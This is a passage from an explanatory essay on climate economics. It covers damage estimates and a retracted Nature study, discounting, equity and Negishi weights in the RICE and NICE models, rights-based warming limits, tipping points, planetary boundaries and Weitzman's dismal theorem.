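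Bilal and Känzig assumed that warming does lasting damage to the level of output rather than to its growth, which they regard as the conservative choice. They still arrived at a social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne, with a confidence interval from $399 to $2,015. Damages on this scale would push the optimum in a model like DICE towards the lowest temperature its constraints allow. They also imply that world output per person would be more than 20 percent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig argue that nobody noticed this loss because it accumulated in small yearly steps. That is possible, but the explanation has to account for a lot of missing income.

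Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, doubt that any study of this kind can succeed. The economic effect of temperature differs between countries and changes as they grow richer, and there isn't enough historical data to estimate all that variation. Curtin reports that removing six observations out of more than 6,000 shrinks the effect in Burke and colleagues' study by about a quarter. The influential cases include Rwanda, whose genocide fell in a hot year, and Armenia, where the Soviet economy collapsed in a cold one. In a statistical model that pools all countries, such events influence the prediction of how warming will affect the United States.

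Curtin objects that Bilal and Känzig have to assume a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño does the same harm as a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases. This may be false, because El Niño also shifts rain and storms around the world in its own way. Bilal and Känzig say their estimates hold up without El Niño, but Curtin finds that the results since 1960, which they used for their damage function, are sensitive to it. Results from the longer record are more robust, but that record leaves out many of the countries most exposed to the climate. Curtin and Burgess conclude that the cost of warming is too uncertain to rely heavily on any single figure, not that warming is harmless, and the sensitivity of the estimates supports their conclusion.

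### The retraction in *Nature*

The best-known recent damage estimate did not hold up. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that past and near-future emissions would lower world income by 19 percent within 26 years. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had used the study to update its climate scenarios.

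According to Retraction Watch (2025), critics pointed out that the projected loss for 2100, 62 percent of world output, was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. They traced the excess to faulty data for Uzbekistan. Without that country's data, the result was close to the rest of the literature. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study treated regions as more independent than they are, and that its results were not statistically significant once he corrected for this.

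After revising their data and method, Kotz and colleagues estimated a loss of 17 percent instead of 19, with a wider range of uncertainty. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025. PIK said in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the researchers would submit a new version, in which damages by mid-century still exceed the cost of cutting emissions. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection.

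The retraction does not affect the earlier recalibrations, which all appeared before the retracted study. Neal and colleagues used its statistical method but applied it to their own national data. Peter Howard and Al McGartland report in *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that their latest survey of the literature gives a loss of 7 percent of output at 3°C without the retracted study, which was one of 38. This is close to the 6.7 percent that Hänsel and colleagues used, though Howard also worked on the survey that produced that figure. Averaging many studies protects against one bad dataset, but it protects less against the problem Curtin and Burgess describe, which affects a whole class of studies.

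### Why so many results land near 2°C

Discounting moves the optimum more than any other single input, according to Hänsel and colleagues. In the original DICE-2016, replacing Nordhaus's discounting values with the median expert view lowers the optimum by 1.1°C, while Howard and Sterner's damages lower it by about 0.7°C after the climate corrections. But the ranking depends on how the experts' views are combined. The median path lowers the original optimum by only 0.5°C, less than the damages do. The spread of expert opinion puts discounting clearly ahead. With carbon removal available and before the limits on speed, the middle 95 percent of experts' views give optima from 0.9 to 2.6°C, with every other input unchanged.

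The choice of discounting also matters less as damages rise. The gap in optimal warming between Nordhaus's discounting and the median view shrinks from 1.1°C in the original model to 0.6°C in the updated one. Glanemann and colleagues found that almost any common choice of discounting gave an optimum of about 2°C or lower. They attribute this to the cost of abatement, which, without carbon removal, rises without limit as the target approaches the warming that has already happened. Once damages are high enough to push the optimum close to that level, raising them further barely lowers the optimum.

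The barrier makes the models' agreement with the Paris limit less impressive than it looks. Very different damage estimates can all put the optimum slightly above today's temperature, which currently means near 2°C. Nothing in these models makes 2°C special, and the German council had reached the same number from past climates. The match is therefore partly a coincidence of parameters and timing.

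The recalibration still counts against Nordhaus's claim that the Paris limits cost more than they are worth. His own model, with his discounting, supports 2°C if one accepts the climate corrections, damages of about 7 percent at 3°C, and deep cuts in other greenhouse gases. Support for 1.5°C is much weaker because it also requires lower discounting and the assumption that cutting those other gases costs nothing.

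The two kinds of ceiling will also diverge if the world delays cutting emissions. A 2°C guardrail stays fixed as the planet warms, but the barrier in Glanemann and colleagues' model rises with the temperature. A planner who repeats their calculation after another few tenths of a degree of warming, with the same assumptions about damages and ethics, will therefore get a higher optimum.

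## Whose losses count: regional damages and equity weights

Most of the models behind these optima treat the world as one economy with one average consumer, so a $100 loss counts the same for a banker as for a subsistence farmer. The social cost of carbon likewise adds up harm to countries at very different stages of development (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016).

Nordhaus's RICE (Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) is a version of DICE that divides the world into 12 regions. Some are single countries, such as China, and others are groups of countries, such as Latin America. *Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon* (Nordhaus 2011) uses RICE to calculate each region's share of the harm from emitting an extra tonne. China bears about a quarter, the largest share, because its economy is big, fast-growing and vulnerable. The United States bears just under a tenth. Russia bears the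 least, because it may benefit from moderate warming.

Knowing where the damage falls changes the total only if a dollar lost in one place counts for more than a dollar lost in another.

### How an equity weight works

The Ramsey rule gives a dollar less value when it goes to a richer generation. An equity weight applies the same idea to individuals:

equity weight = (reference income / own income)^η

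Suppose one person earns $40,000 a year, another earns $4,000, and each loses $100. With an elasticity η of 1, the poor person's loss counts ten times as much as the rich person's. With an η of 2, it counts a hundred times as much. The weighted total also depends on the reference income, as these figures for an η of 1 show:

| Reference income | Rich person's loss | Poor person's loss | Weighted total |
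|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| $22,000, the average | $55 | $550 | $605 |
| $4,000 | $10 | $100 | $110 |

The reference income only sets the unit of measurement, but it can mislead a planner who weights the losses but not the cost of preventing them. If prevention costs $500, it looks worthwhile in the top two rows and wasteful in the bottom one. If the planner weights the cost as well, prevention in all three rows is worth 2.2 times its cost if the rich person pays and only 0.22 times its cost if the poor person pays.

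### Negishi weights

When a regional model gives more weight to a poor person's dollar, moving money from rich regions to poor ones can raise total welfare much faster than cutting emissions. The model's optimal policy is therefore to transfer money until incomes are equal. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes several modellers who wanted to prevent this result. One group wrote that climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

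Climate modellers found a solution in a theorem by the economist Takashi Negishi. He proved in 1960 that maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's welfare gives the outcome of a competitive market if each person's weight is the inverse of what an extra dollar is worth to them. Modellers first run their model without transfers and calculate what an extra dollar is worth in each region and period. They then weight each region's welfare by the inverse of that value and run the model again.

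In the example with an η of 1, the rich person's welfare gets ten times the weight of the poor person's. This cancels the greater value of a dollar to the poor person, so both $100 losses count equally and transferring money between the two no longer raises the total. The weights also lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

Stanton objects that this makes human welfare count for more in rich regions and treats the present income distribution as fixed. The result is optimal only if income cannot be redistributed, yet rich countries already give some aid. Stanton also finds the method inconsistent. When comparing generations, modellers assume that a dollar matters less to richer people, which favours slower emission cuts, but they cancel this assumption when comparing regions. Few users of the results know this, so Stanton suggests that modellers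 at least disclose the weights, and ideally publish results with and without them.

One reply, familiar from the dispute over discounting, is that these models describe markets and don't prescribe what is fair. Alan Manne, who built one of them, interpreted the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". Kelleher recounts that Nordhaus drew a related distinction at a 2012 symposium between climate policy, which removes the waste caused by unpriced emissions, and distributional policy, which decides who gets the gains. The philosopher John Broome, a prominent critic of Nordhaus, also separates the two questions. But many policies would remove the waste, and each would leave a different distribution. Kelleher concludes that an economist who sets distribution aside cannot call one of those policies more optimal than the others.

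The wish to prevent huge transfers doesn't justify Negishi weights either, since a modeller can forbid transfers directly. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) ruled them out in the RICE model and compared Negishi weights with weighting everyone's welfare equally. With one carbon price for the whole world, equal weights raised the optimal price in 2025 by about 15 percent. This is a modest change compared with the effect of discounting in Nordhaus's 2011 calculations, where lowering pure time preference from 1.5 to 1 percent roughly tripled the social cost of carbon.

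Equal weights could also have lowered the carbon price. Lang shows that they raise it only if poorer countries would choose a higher global price than richer countries would. Negishi weights work roughly like giving each dollar a vote, and equal weights like giving each person one. In RICE, equal weights raise the price because of Africa, which has the highest damage from an extra tonne of emissions and the fastest population growth. The best global price for Africa is more than twice the best one for the United States.

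The effect is larger when carbon prices can differ between regions. Suppose avoiding a tonne would cost either a poor person $20 or a rich person $50. With the incomes and elasticity of the earlier example, losing $20 hurts the poor person as much as losing $200 would hurt the rich one, so the rich person's cut does less harm although it costs more. A planner who counts everyone's welfare equally therefore sets higher carbon prices in rich regions than in poor ones. In Lang's results, the extra cuts in rich regions outweigh the smaller cuts in the poorest, and cumulative world emissions are 21 percent lower than with Negishi weights.

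Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021), in *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, found an effect in the same direction in two leading models. Peak temperature was lower when they maximized total welfare than when they minimized the cost in money, because cutting emissions then did less harm to human development.

### Poor people inside rich regions

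A regional average still hides the poor people within each region. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) splits each of the 12 regions in RICE into five income groups of equal size, creating the Nested Inequalities Climate-Economy model (NICE). The split raises measured world inequality from 0.55 to 0.65 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has all of it.

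They kept Nordhaus's values of 1.5 percent for pure time preference and 2 for η, so that any change in the results would come from how inequality was described. They also ruled out transfers and kept a single carbon price for the whole world. Then they varied how each region's damage is divided among its income groups.

Their illustration uses two equally large groups, with incomes of $4,000 and $40,000 per person. Climate damage takes 5 percent of their combined income, or $2,200 for each pair of people, one from each group. The last column, calculated here with an η of 2, compares the total welfare loss.

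| How damage falls | Poor person loses | Rich person loses | Harm to welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | 1 |
| Equally | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | 6.6 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | 17.3 |

When damage is proportional to income, the optimal carbon price in NICE is almost the same as in a model with no inequality inside regions. The price rises considerably when everyone in a region loses the same amount. When damage is inversely proportional to income, the price is about as high as the one RICE gives with Stern's much lower discounting. Dennig and colleagues conclude that the distribution of damage may matter as much as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discounting.

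Optimal warming falls as the carbon price rises, and with inverse damage it also follows a path close to the one under Stern's discounting. In Nordhaus's 2011 version of RICE, optimal warming peaks at 2.88°C and averages 2.55°C between 2050 and 2300. With a pure time preference of 1 percent, the average falls to nearly 2°C. Stern uses only 0.1 percent, so inverse damage would probably bring the optimum to around 2°C or lower.

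The poorest people fare very differently from the average. With no climate policy and equal losses, the poorest fifth of Africans hardly share in economic growth, or they grow richer and later lose the gains. With inverse damage, their consumption fails to grow even under the policy that is optimal in standard RICE, although most of the decline in these scenarios comes after 2100. A model built on the assumption that everyone in the future will be rich discounts these people's losses as if they were rich.

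The strength of this case depends on the damage assumption, for which there is little evidence. Dennig and colleagues think poor people probably lose a larger share of their income than rich people do. The one numerical estimate they cite, for tropical storms, falls between the proportional and equal cases. Under inverse damage, poor people lose more dollars than rich people. That is hard to believe for property, since poor people own so little, but more plausible for harm to health or the loss of a subsistence harvest. Even the middle case, where everyone loses the same amount, raises the optimal price considerably.

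Governments could in principle use climate policy only to address climate change and help poor people directly, as Nordhaus and Broome's division suggests. Dennig and colleagues tested this by adding a flat tax on consumption and sharing the proceeds equally within each region. If damage falls equally, the tax would have to be 65 percent everywhere to bring the optimal carbon price down to the standard level, even assuming that it discouraged nobody from working. No amount of aid from the four richest regions to the other eight could do the same, because it did not reach poor people within each region precisely enough. Redistribution on this scale is very unlikely, so the prospect of it is a weak justification for a low carbon price.

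### When weighting favours weaker policy

Equity weights apply to the cost of cutting emissions too. NICE assumes that people pay for cuts in proportion to their income. But poor households often spend a larger share of their budget on energy, so a carbon tax can take a larger share of their income. Dennig and colleagues note that the optimal carbon price would then be lower. It would be higher if policy shielded poor households from the cost.

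A government can do that by returning the revenue from a carbon tax. Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues (2025), in *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy*, studied a scheme that also pays vulnerable countries for loss and damage. The scheme improved welfare in those countries considerably while using only a modest share of the world's carbon revenue in the medium term. The poorest households in every country could gain, especially if governments also redistributed money at home. The result depends on countries sharing the revenue, and a carbon tax without such payments could leave the same households worse off.

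Nordhaus found in 2011 that equity weighting usually lowers the social cost of carbon. Some earlier work weighted only income differences between people alive at the same time. Nordhaus followed David Anthoff, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Tol and also weighted differences across time. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people 70 years from now will be four times as rich as people today. With an η of 1, their losses get a quarter of the weight. If the people paying for emission cuts today are four times as rich as the world average, the two effects cancel.

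The choice of who pays therefore makes a large difference. With an η of 1 and no pure time preference, Nordhaus's figures come to about $255 per tonne of carbon dioxide if the whole world pays and about $840 if rich countries pay.

*Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), an article in *Science*, found that weighting by income raises the social cost of carbon eightfold. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nordhaus's "unweighted" figure makes no allowance for the greater wealth of later generations. His weights therefore add the discount for growth that most economists apply anyway, whereas the *Science* article treats income weighting separately from the choice of discount rate. Equity weights across countries, which Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner helped pioneer in 1996, tend to raise the social cost of carbon when rich people are paying, while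 weights across generations lower it as long as the victims are richer than the people who pay.

### Governments that used the weights

Britain's first official estimate of the social cost of carbon, in 2002, used equity weights, and Germany's environment agency has also used them. In the United States, the White House budget office permitted them in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its main guide to analysing regulations. Federal agencies could choose whether to weight by income, but those that did had to apply the weights to all costs and benefits. They could present the weighted result as their main analysis or as a check on an unweighted one.

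This rule prevented an agency from weighting the benefits for poor people while ignoring what they would pay. Even so, most experts who reviewed the draft advised against the new approach to distribution, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

Agencies had little time to use the weights. The Food and Drug Administration published the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in 2024 (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis*, 2025). The Trump administration rescinded the revised circular early in 2025 and brought back the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). On 8 April, budget director Russell Vought also revoked the 2023 version of a companion guide on discount rates and reinstated the 1992 version (*Rescission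 and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Cordes, one of the reviewers, still supports updating the guidance, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

### People a weighted sum can sacrifice

Equity weights give poor people's losses more weight, but however large the weight, small savings for enough other people can still outweigh a severe loss. Suppose 10,000 people live on a low-lying atoll, earn $4,000 a year each, and will each lose homes and land worth $100,000 if the sea keeps rising. Their combined loss is $1 billion, which an equity weight of 10 raises to $10 billion. Suppose also that saving the atoll would cost a billion people who earn $40,000 a year an extra $20 each, or $20 billion in total. Letting the atoll flood then has the lower weighted cost, even though each islander loses $100,000 and everyone else saves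 only $20. An η of 2 raises the weight to 100, which justifies saving the atoll only if the cost is below $100 per person.

People who argue from rights reject this kind of addition because, in their view, some harms wrong the victims no matter how much everyone else gains. Small island states made this kind of case in climate negotiations when they campaigned for a 1.5°C limit under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". They have contributed very little to warming, and rising seas threaten the existence of some of them. Dennig and colleagues mention a similar idea of justice, that affluent people today should not benefit from activities that harm poor people later. A guardrail fits this view because it does not allow gains to some people to offset harms to others.

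Economists can misread such a demand as a claim about total damage. Nordhaus calculated that a 2°C ceiling would be optimal only if damages were about four times his estimate, and he treated the governments' target as if it reflected a belief that damages were that high. An islander could accept Nordhaus's estimate and still demand a stricter limit, because the objection concerns who suffers the damage.

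A welfare economist can answer by giving the worst-off more weight. As η rises without limit, the planner comes to care only about the person with the least, so a high enough η can bring a weighted sum as close as one likes to protecting the islanders. But η is also part of the discount rate, so raising it reduces the weight on losses to anyone projected to be richer than people today. In one of Nordhaus's cases, an η of 2 with no pure time preference cut the social cost of carbon to 1 percent of the unweighted figure. Raising η therefore helps the future poor only if the model represents them separately from the future rich, as NICE does.

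The economist can also point out that a strict limit harms people too. If it keeps a poor family from getting electricity, that family can also appeal to its rights, and there may be no policy that harms nobody. This is a serious objection to any limit that makes poor people pay, but a weaker one to a limit that rich countries pay for, like the one in the atoll example.

*A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules* offers a more conciliatory answer. It argues that someone who cares only about welfare can have good reason to respect other principles, because the world is too complex for anyone to trace all of a policy's effects. Such principles may reflect accumulated knowledge that a model lacks. An economist could support the islanders' limit on these grounds, but only until a better model showed that breaking it would do more good, and the islanders want a guarantee that would hold even then.

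Even a 1.5°C limit would not fully protect the most vulnerable people. Marc Fleurbaey, one of the economists behind NICE, warned that catastrophes are "bound to occur for the most vulnerable populations" at lower temperatures too (Princeton SPIA's *More Aggressive Climate Policies Are Needed to Save the Future Poor* (2015)). If people have a right not to be harmed in this way, so do those who suffer when warming stays below the limit. The argument from rights therefore supports payments for loss and damage as well as a ceiling on warming.

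## Tipping points and planetary boundaries as grounds for a hard limit

An argument from rights can support a ceiling on warming even if damage rises smoothly with temperature. Another defence of a hard limit is based on physical thresholds in parts of the climate system, beyond which change becomes self-sustaining. If scientists could locate those thresholds, governments might be able to base a limit on them without first agreeing on values.

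### Where the thresholds lie

In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence and shortlisted sixteen systems that could tip. They define a tipping point as a level of warming beyond which change in part of the climate system sustains itself and has substantial, widespread effects.

Greenland's ice sheet illustrates how a tipping point works. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Beyond some level of warming, this feedback is strong enough to destroy the ice sheet even if the planet stops warming. Arctic summer sea ice has no such tipping point. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice, which speeds up the melting, but the effect is too weak to sustain the loss by itself. The sea ice limit that Bossy and colleagues tested therefore has to be justified by the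 value of the ice.

The table gives the 2022 estimates for six of the systems, in degrees above the pre-industrial level. The last column shows how the Global Tipping Points Report of 2025 describes the same thresholds.

| System | Lowest | Central | Highest | Time to complete | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8°C | 1.5°C | 3.0°C | 10,000 years | 0.8 to 3.4°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0°C | 1.5°C | 3.0°C | 2,000 years | 1 to 3°C |
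| Tropical coral reefs | 1.0°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C | 10 years | 1 to 1.5°C |
| Deep mixing in the Labrador Sea | 1.1°C | 1.8°C | 3.8°C | 10 years | around 1.5°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 2.0°C | 3.5°C | 6.0°C | 100 years | 1.5 to 2°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4°C | 4.0°C | 8.0°C | 50 years | around 2°C |

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" above the lowest estimate of a threshold and "likely" above the central one. These words express expert judgement, not measured probabilities. On this scale, warming of 1.5 to 2°C makes six tipping points likely and four more possible. Only a limit of about 1°C would keep the risk to a minimum, and the planet has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C.

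The 2025 revisions raised some threshold estimates and lowered others. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, raised the upper end of the range for Greenland because a new study found that nearly all the ice would melt only at 3.2 to 3.4°C. For West Antarctica they kept the old range but warned that even 1°C may be too warm in the long run, and suggested 0.5°C as a precautionary limit. According to Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, the central estimate for coral reefs is 1.2°C, which the world has passed, and the reefs are virtually certain to tip even if warming stops at 1.5°C. The Amazon figure is lower partly because it accounts for deforestation, which the 2022 estimate left out.

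The estimated tipping threshold for the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north, has changed the most. In 2022 the central estimate was 4°C, with low confidence. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* now says the threshold is likely to be around 2°C, while Abrams and colleagues still describe the likelihood of tipping as uncertain. Because the estimate could halve in three years, it is a weak basis for a permanent limit.

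The sixteen central estimates range from 1.5°C for Greenland to 7.5°C for the main part of East Antarctica's ice. They therefore don't provide a single physical limit, and governments still have to decide which systems to protect and how much risk to accept for each. Governments can't avoid this choice by relying on past climates either. The German council derived its ceiling from the last warm period before the present one, but Abrams and colleagues report that part of Greenland's ice sheet collapsed during that period.

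A single ceiling also doesn't account for how long the heat lasts. Coral reefs can die within a decade, so protecting them requires a limit on peak warming. An ice sheet can survive a few decades above its threshold if the planet then cools, so protecting it depends on limiting the length of the overshoot and the temperature at which the climate settles. Global Tipping Points recommends returning below 1.5°C before 2100 and below 1°C in the longer run. The Atlantic circulation may also be sensitive to the speed of warming, which lends some support to the council's other guardrail.

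### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues extended this reasoning from the climate to the whole planet. They proposed nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure on systems such as the climate, the oceans, fresh water and biodiversity. They called the range within all nine limits a "safe operating space for humanity".

Scientists place a planetary boundary at the lower end of an estimated zone in which a threshold may lie or the risk becomes serious, so the boundary is not itself a threshold. The climate boundary is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and in recent assessments the zone extends to 450. These concentrations would eventually warm the planet by about 1.0°C and 2.1°C, according to the formula in DICE-2023 and ignoring other gases. The concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now above 420.

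Rockström and colleagues judged in 2009 that humanity had crossed three of the boundaries. The count rose to six in a 2023 assessment and to seven in the Planetary Health Check of 2025, which added ocean acidification.

Rockström and colleagues acknowledged that placing the boundary at the lower end of the zone of uncertainty is a choice about risk. This placement also means that if scientists become less sure where a threshold lies, the zone widens and the boundary gets stricter, although nothing in the climate has changed. A planner who weighs costs against benefits may respond to the same increase in uncertainty by allowing more warming.

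### A known cliff and an uncertain one

The one-variable example from the start, where the best temperature was 2.6°C, shows why. Suppose that part of the climate system fails at some threshold and that the failure costs 1 percent of output. The planner knows the cost but may not know the threshold, in which case the planner treats every temperature in the stated range as equally likely to be the threshold.

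| Where the threshold lies | Best warming | Chance of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2°C | 2.0°C | 0 |
| Between 1.9 and 2.1°C | 1.9°C | 0 |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5°C | 2.2°C | 70% |
| Between 1 and 3°C | 2.4°C | 70% |

If the location of the tipping point is known, the planner stops there, as before. If it is slightly uncertain, the planner stops at the lower end of the range, where a planetary boundary would be. If the range is wide, each step of warming adds so little risk that the planner accepts it, as happened with the safe minimum standard. Expected harm then rises gradually with warming instead of jumping at a known point.

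The last row uses Armstrong McKay and colleagues' range for West Antarctica. In that case, the best temperature falls to 2°C only if the failure costs about 3 percent of output, compared with half a percent when the threshold was known.

This weakens the case for deriving a hard limit from tipping points, but they are still dangerous. With sixteen tipping points whose thresholds are uncertain, expected damage rises much faster with warming than it would with one. That is a reason to raise the damage function, by an amount that depends on how much damage tipping would cause.

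### What tipping adds to the price of carbon

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers that had put tipping points into economic models. Only 21 represented the underlying physics. Others assumed, for example, an arbitrary fall in world output. Dietz and colleagues rebuilt the more realistic treatments of eight tipping points inside a single model and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

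Together, the eight tipping points raised the average social cost of carbon by 24.5 percent, from $52 to $65 a tonne. The table shows how much each added on its own.

| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Release of frozen methane from the seabed | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
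| Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective ice and snow | −1.7% |

The tipping term in DICE-2023 is based on this study. A one-quarter increase in damages is modest, and in the one-variable example it lowers the best temperature only from 2.6 to 2.4°C.

Tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by 19 percent in the median run, but by more than 132 percent in the worst half percent of runs. When Dietz and colleagues also varied their economic and scientific assumptions, the average increase rose to 43 percent, and tipping at least doubled the social cost of carbon in about a tenth of the runs.

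More than half of the 24.5 percent comes from seabed methane, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues don't count as a tipping point. Methane deposits break down at different temperatures in different places, so the total release grows roughly in line with warming. The largest item in the best-known estimate of the cost of tipping points therefore probably has no sharp threshold.

Several of the other figures are low because the models omit some effects. The 0.1 percent figure for the Amazon covers only the carbon its trees would release, about five years of current emissions, and excludes the value of the forest and its rainfall. The Atlantic slowdown appears as a small benefit because it cools some countries that would otherwise overheat. In a 2022 reply to critics, Dietz and colleagues called their estimates "a probable lower bound".

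Other economists have found far larger effects. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, 2016) models a planner who faces three tipping points at unknown temperatures. One strengthens warming, one weakens the natural uptake of carbon and one makes damages rise more steeply. Including them nearly doubled the optimal carbon tax and lowered peak warming on the optimal path by about 1°C. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Yongyang Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek, 2016) models five tipping points. Including these raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 a tonne, and the best policy kept warming below 1.5°C.

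### Why the models disagree

Much of the gap comes from the assumed size of the shock. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assumed that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would eventually cost 15 percent of world output. Dietz and colleagues modelled a slowdown and counted only its effect on national temperatures. Neither treatment is based on much evidence about how such a change would affect an economy.

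The speed of a tipping process matters in cost-benefit analysis because later damage is discounted more. Even a fast collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would take about 500 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a trillion dollars of damage 500 years from now is worth about $50 million today. The ice sheets therefore add little to the social cost of carbon, although their loss would raise the sea by many metres. A guardrail involves no discounting, so a government that wants to keep the ice sheets can set a limit to protect them. This is probably the deepest difference between the two methods on tipping, and better climate science won't resolve it.

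The models also give different results for interactions between tipping points. In the model by Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, passing one threshold can make others much more likely, and the carbon price then jumps. They took the strength of these links from a survey of experts. Dietz and colleagues found that interactions made no difference to the total, because harmful and helpful ones cancelled out. Abrams and colleagues assessed 20 interactions and judged most of them destabilizing, which supports the more pessimistic models, though the strength of many links is unknown.

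The estimated effect of tipping also depends on the planner's attitude to risk. When Dietz and colleagues raised the elasticity η to 2, the average effect rose to 58 percent, while the median rose only from 19 to 22 percent. A few disastrous runs caused the difference. In the standard welfare function, a higher η also raises the discount rate. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek used a function that separates the two, so their planner can be more averse to risk without discounting later generations more heavily. Their eightfold increase comes partly from this change in preferences and only partly from the climate.

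Even when a cost-benefit model includes a tipping point, its optimal policy can allow substantial warming. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) models twelve overlapping generations and a tipping threshold that drifts randomly between 2.5 and 3.5°C. Without climate policy, warming averages about 3°C after 150 years. The carbon tax that maximizes total welfare lowers this to 2.7°C, but it reduces consumption by up to 5 percent for some of the people alive at the start. If no generation may be made worse off, the optimal tax is much lower and warming ends just under 3°C.

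These temperatures are weak evidence about tipping in general. The model's threshold can never be below 2.5°C, and reaching it causes no sudden loss. The tipping term costs only about 1 percent of output at the threshold. Abatement is also extremely expensive in the model. Eliminating all emissions would cost 70 percent of output, compared with 10.9 percent in DICE-2023 at its 2020 starting point. Kübler and colleagues chose the 70 percent figure so that full abatement would never be optimal.

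Their more useful finding is that even the mild tax that harms no generation reduced the worst losses from above 15 percent of output to below 12 percent, while average losses hardly changed. So a policy can be valuable mainly as insurance, which comparing average temperatures doesn't show.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a small chance of extreme warming could dominate a cost-benefit calculation. His "dismal theorem" starts from climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Limited evidence means that nobody can rule out very high values, and their probability may shrink only slowly as the values rise, giving the distribution a "fat tail". Extreme warming could push consumption towards zero, and in the usual welfare function the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value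 grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite, and the planner should give up almost anything today to pass a little more on.

Suppose climate change might halve consumption, halve it again, and so on, with each further halving a third as likely as the last. If η is 2, each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Each step then adds four thirds as much to the dollar's expected value as the step before, so the sum grows without limit. If each halving were only a tenth as likely as the last, each step would add 40 percent as much as the step before, and the sum would be finite. With a truly fat tail, the probabilities eventually shrink more slowly than any fixed ratio, so the sum is infinite for any η above zero.

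Assuming that consumption never falls below some floor removes the infinity, but the result then depends on the level of the floor, which nobody can observe. In the first version of the example, a floor at about a thousandth of normal consumption makes an extra future dollar worth 51 times what it would be worth without the risk. A floor at about a millionth raises the multiple to 944.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions: strong aversion to risk, a very fat tail, and a society that cannot learn about the danger and change course in time. He also pointed out that if consumption near zero is infinitely bad, people should pay almost any amount to avoid the tiniest chance of it from any source, including an asteroid, but nobody does this.

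Nordhaus is right that Weitzman's infinity, taken literally, can't guide policy, because it would justify the greatest possible effort at any cost and doesn't identify a temperature at which to stop. His point about learning is less reassuring for tipping points, because people may discover a threshold only after crossing it. Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, notes that other economists have also questioned Weitzman's assumptions, but thinks Weitzman exposed a real weakness in cost-benefit analysis while the effects of warming remain so uncertain. The same tail is also a problem for hard limits. If climate sensitivity has no upper bound, no policy can guarantee that warming stays below a given temperature, so a limit needs a safety level.

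### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

So far we have assumed that a single planner decides. With nearly two hundred governments deciding, a threshold also changes what each one gains by cheating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten countries must together avoid 100 tonnes of emissions to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them $20, and that avoiding a tonne costs $1. If the countries have pledged exactly 100 tonnes, a country that withholds one tonne saves $1 but loses $20, so it keeps its promise. Now suppose the required amount is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 tonnes. A country that withholds a tonne still saves $1, but it raises the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which on average costs that country 20 cents and all ten countries together $2. Each country therefore gains by breaking the agreement, even though they would all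 be better off if everyone kept it.

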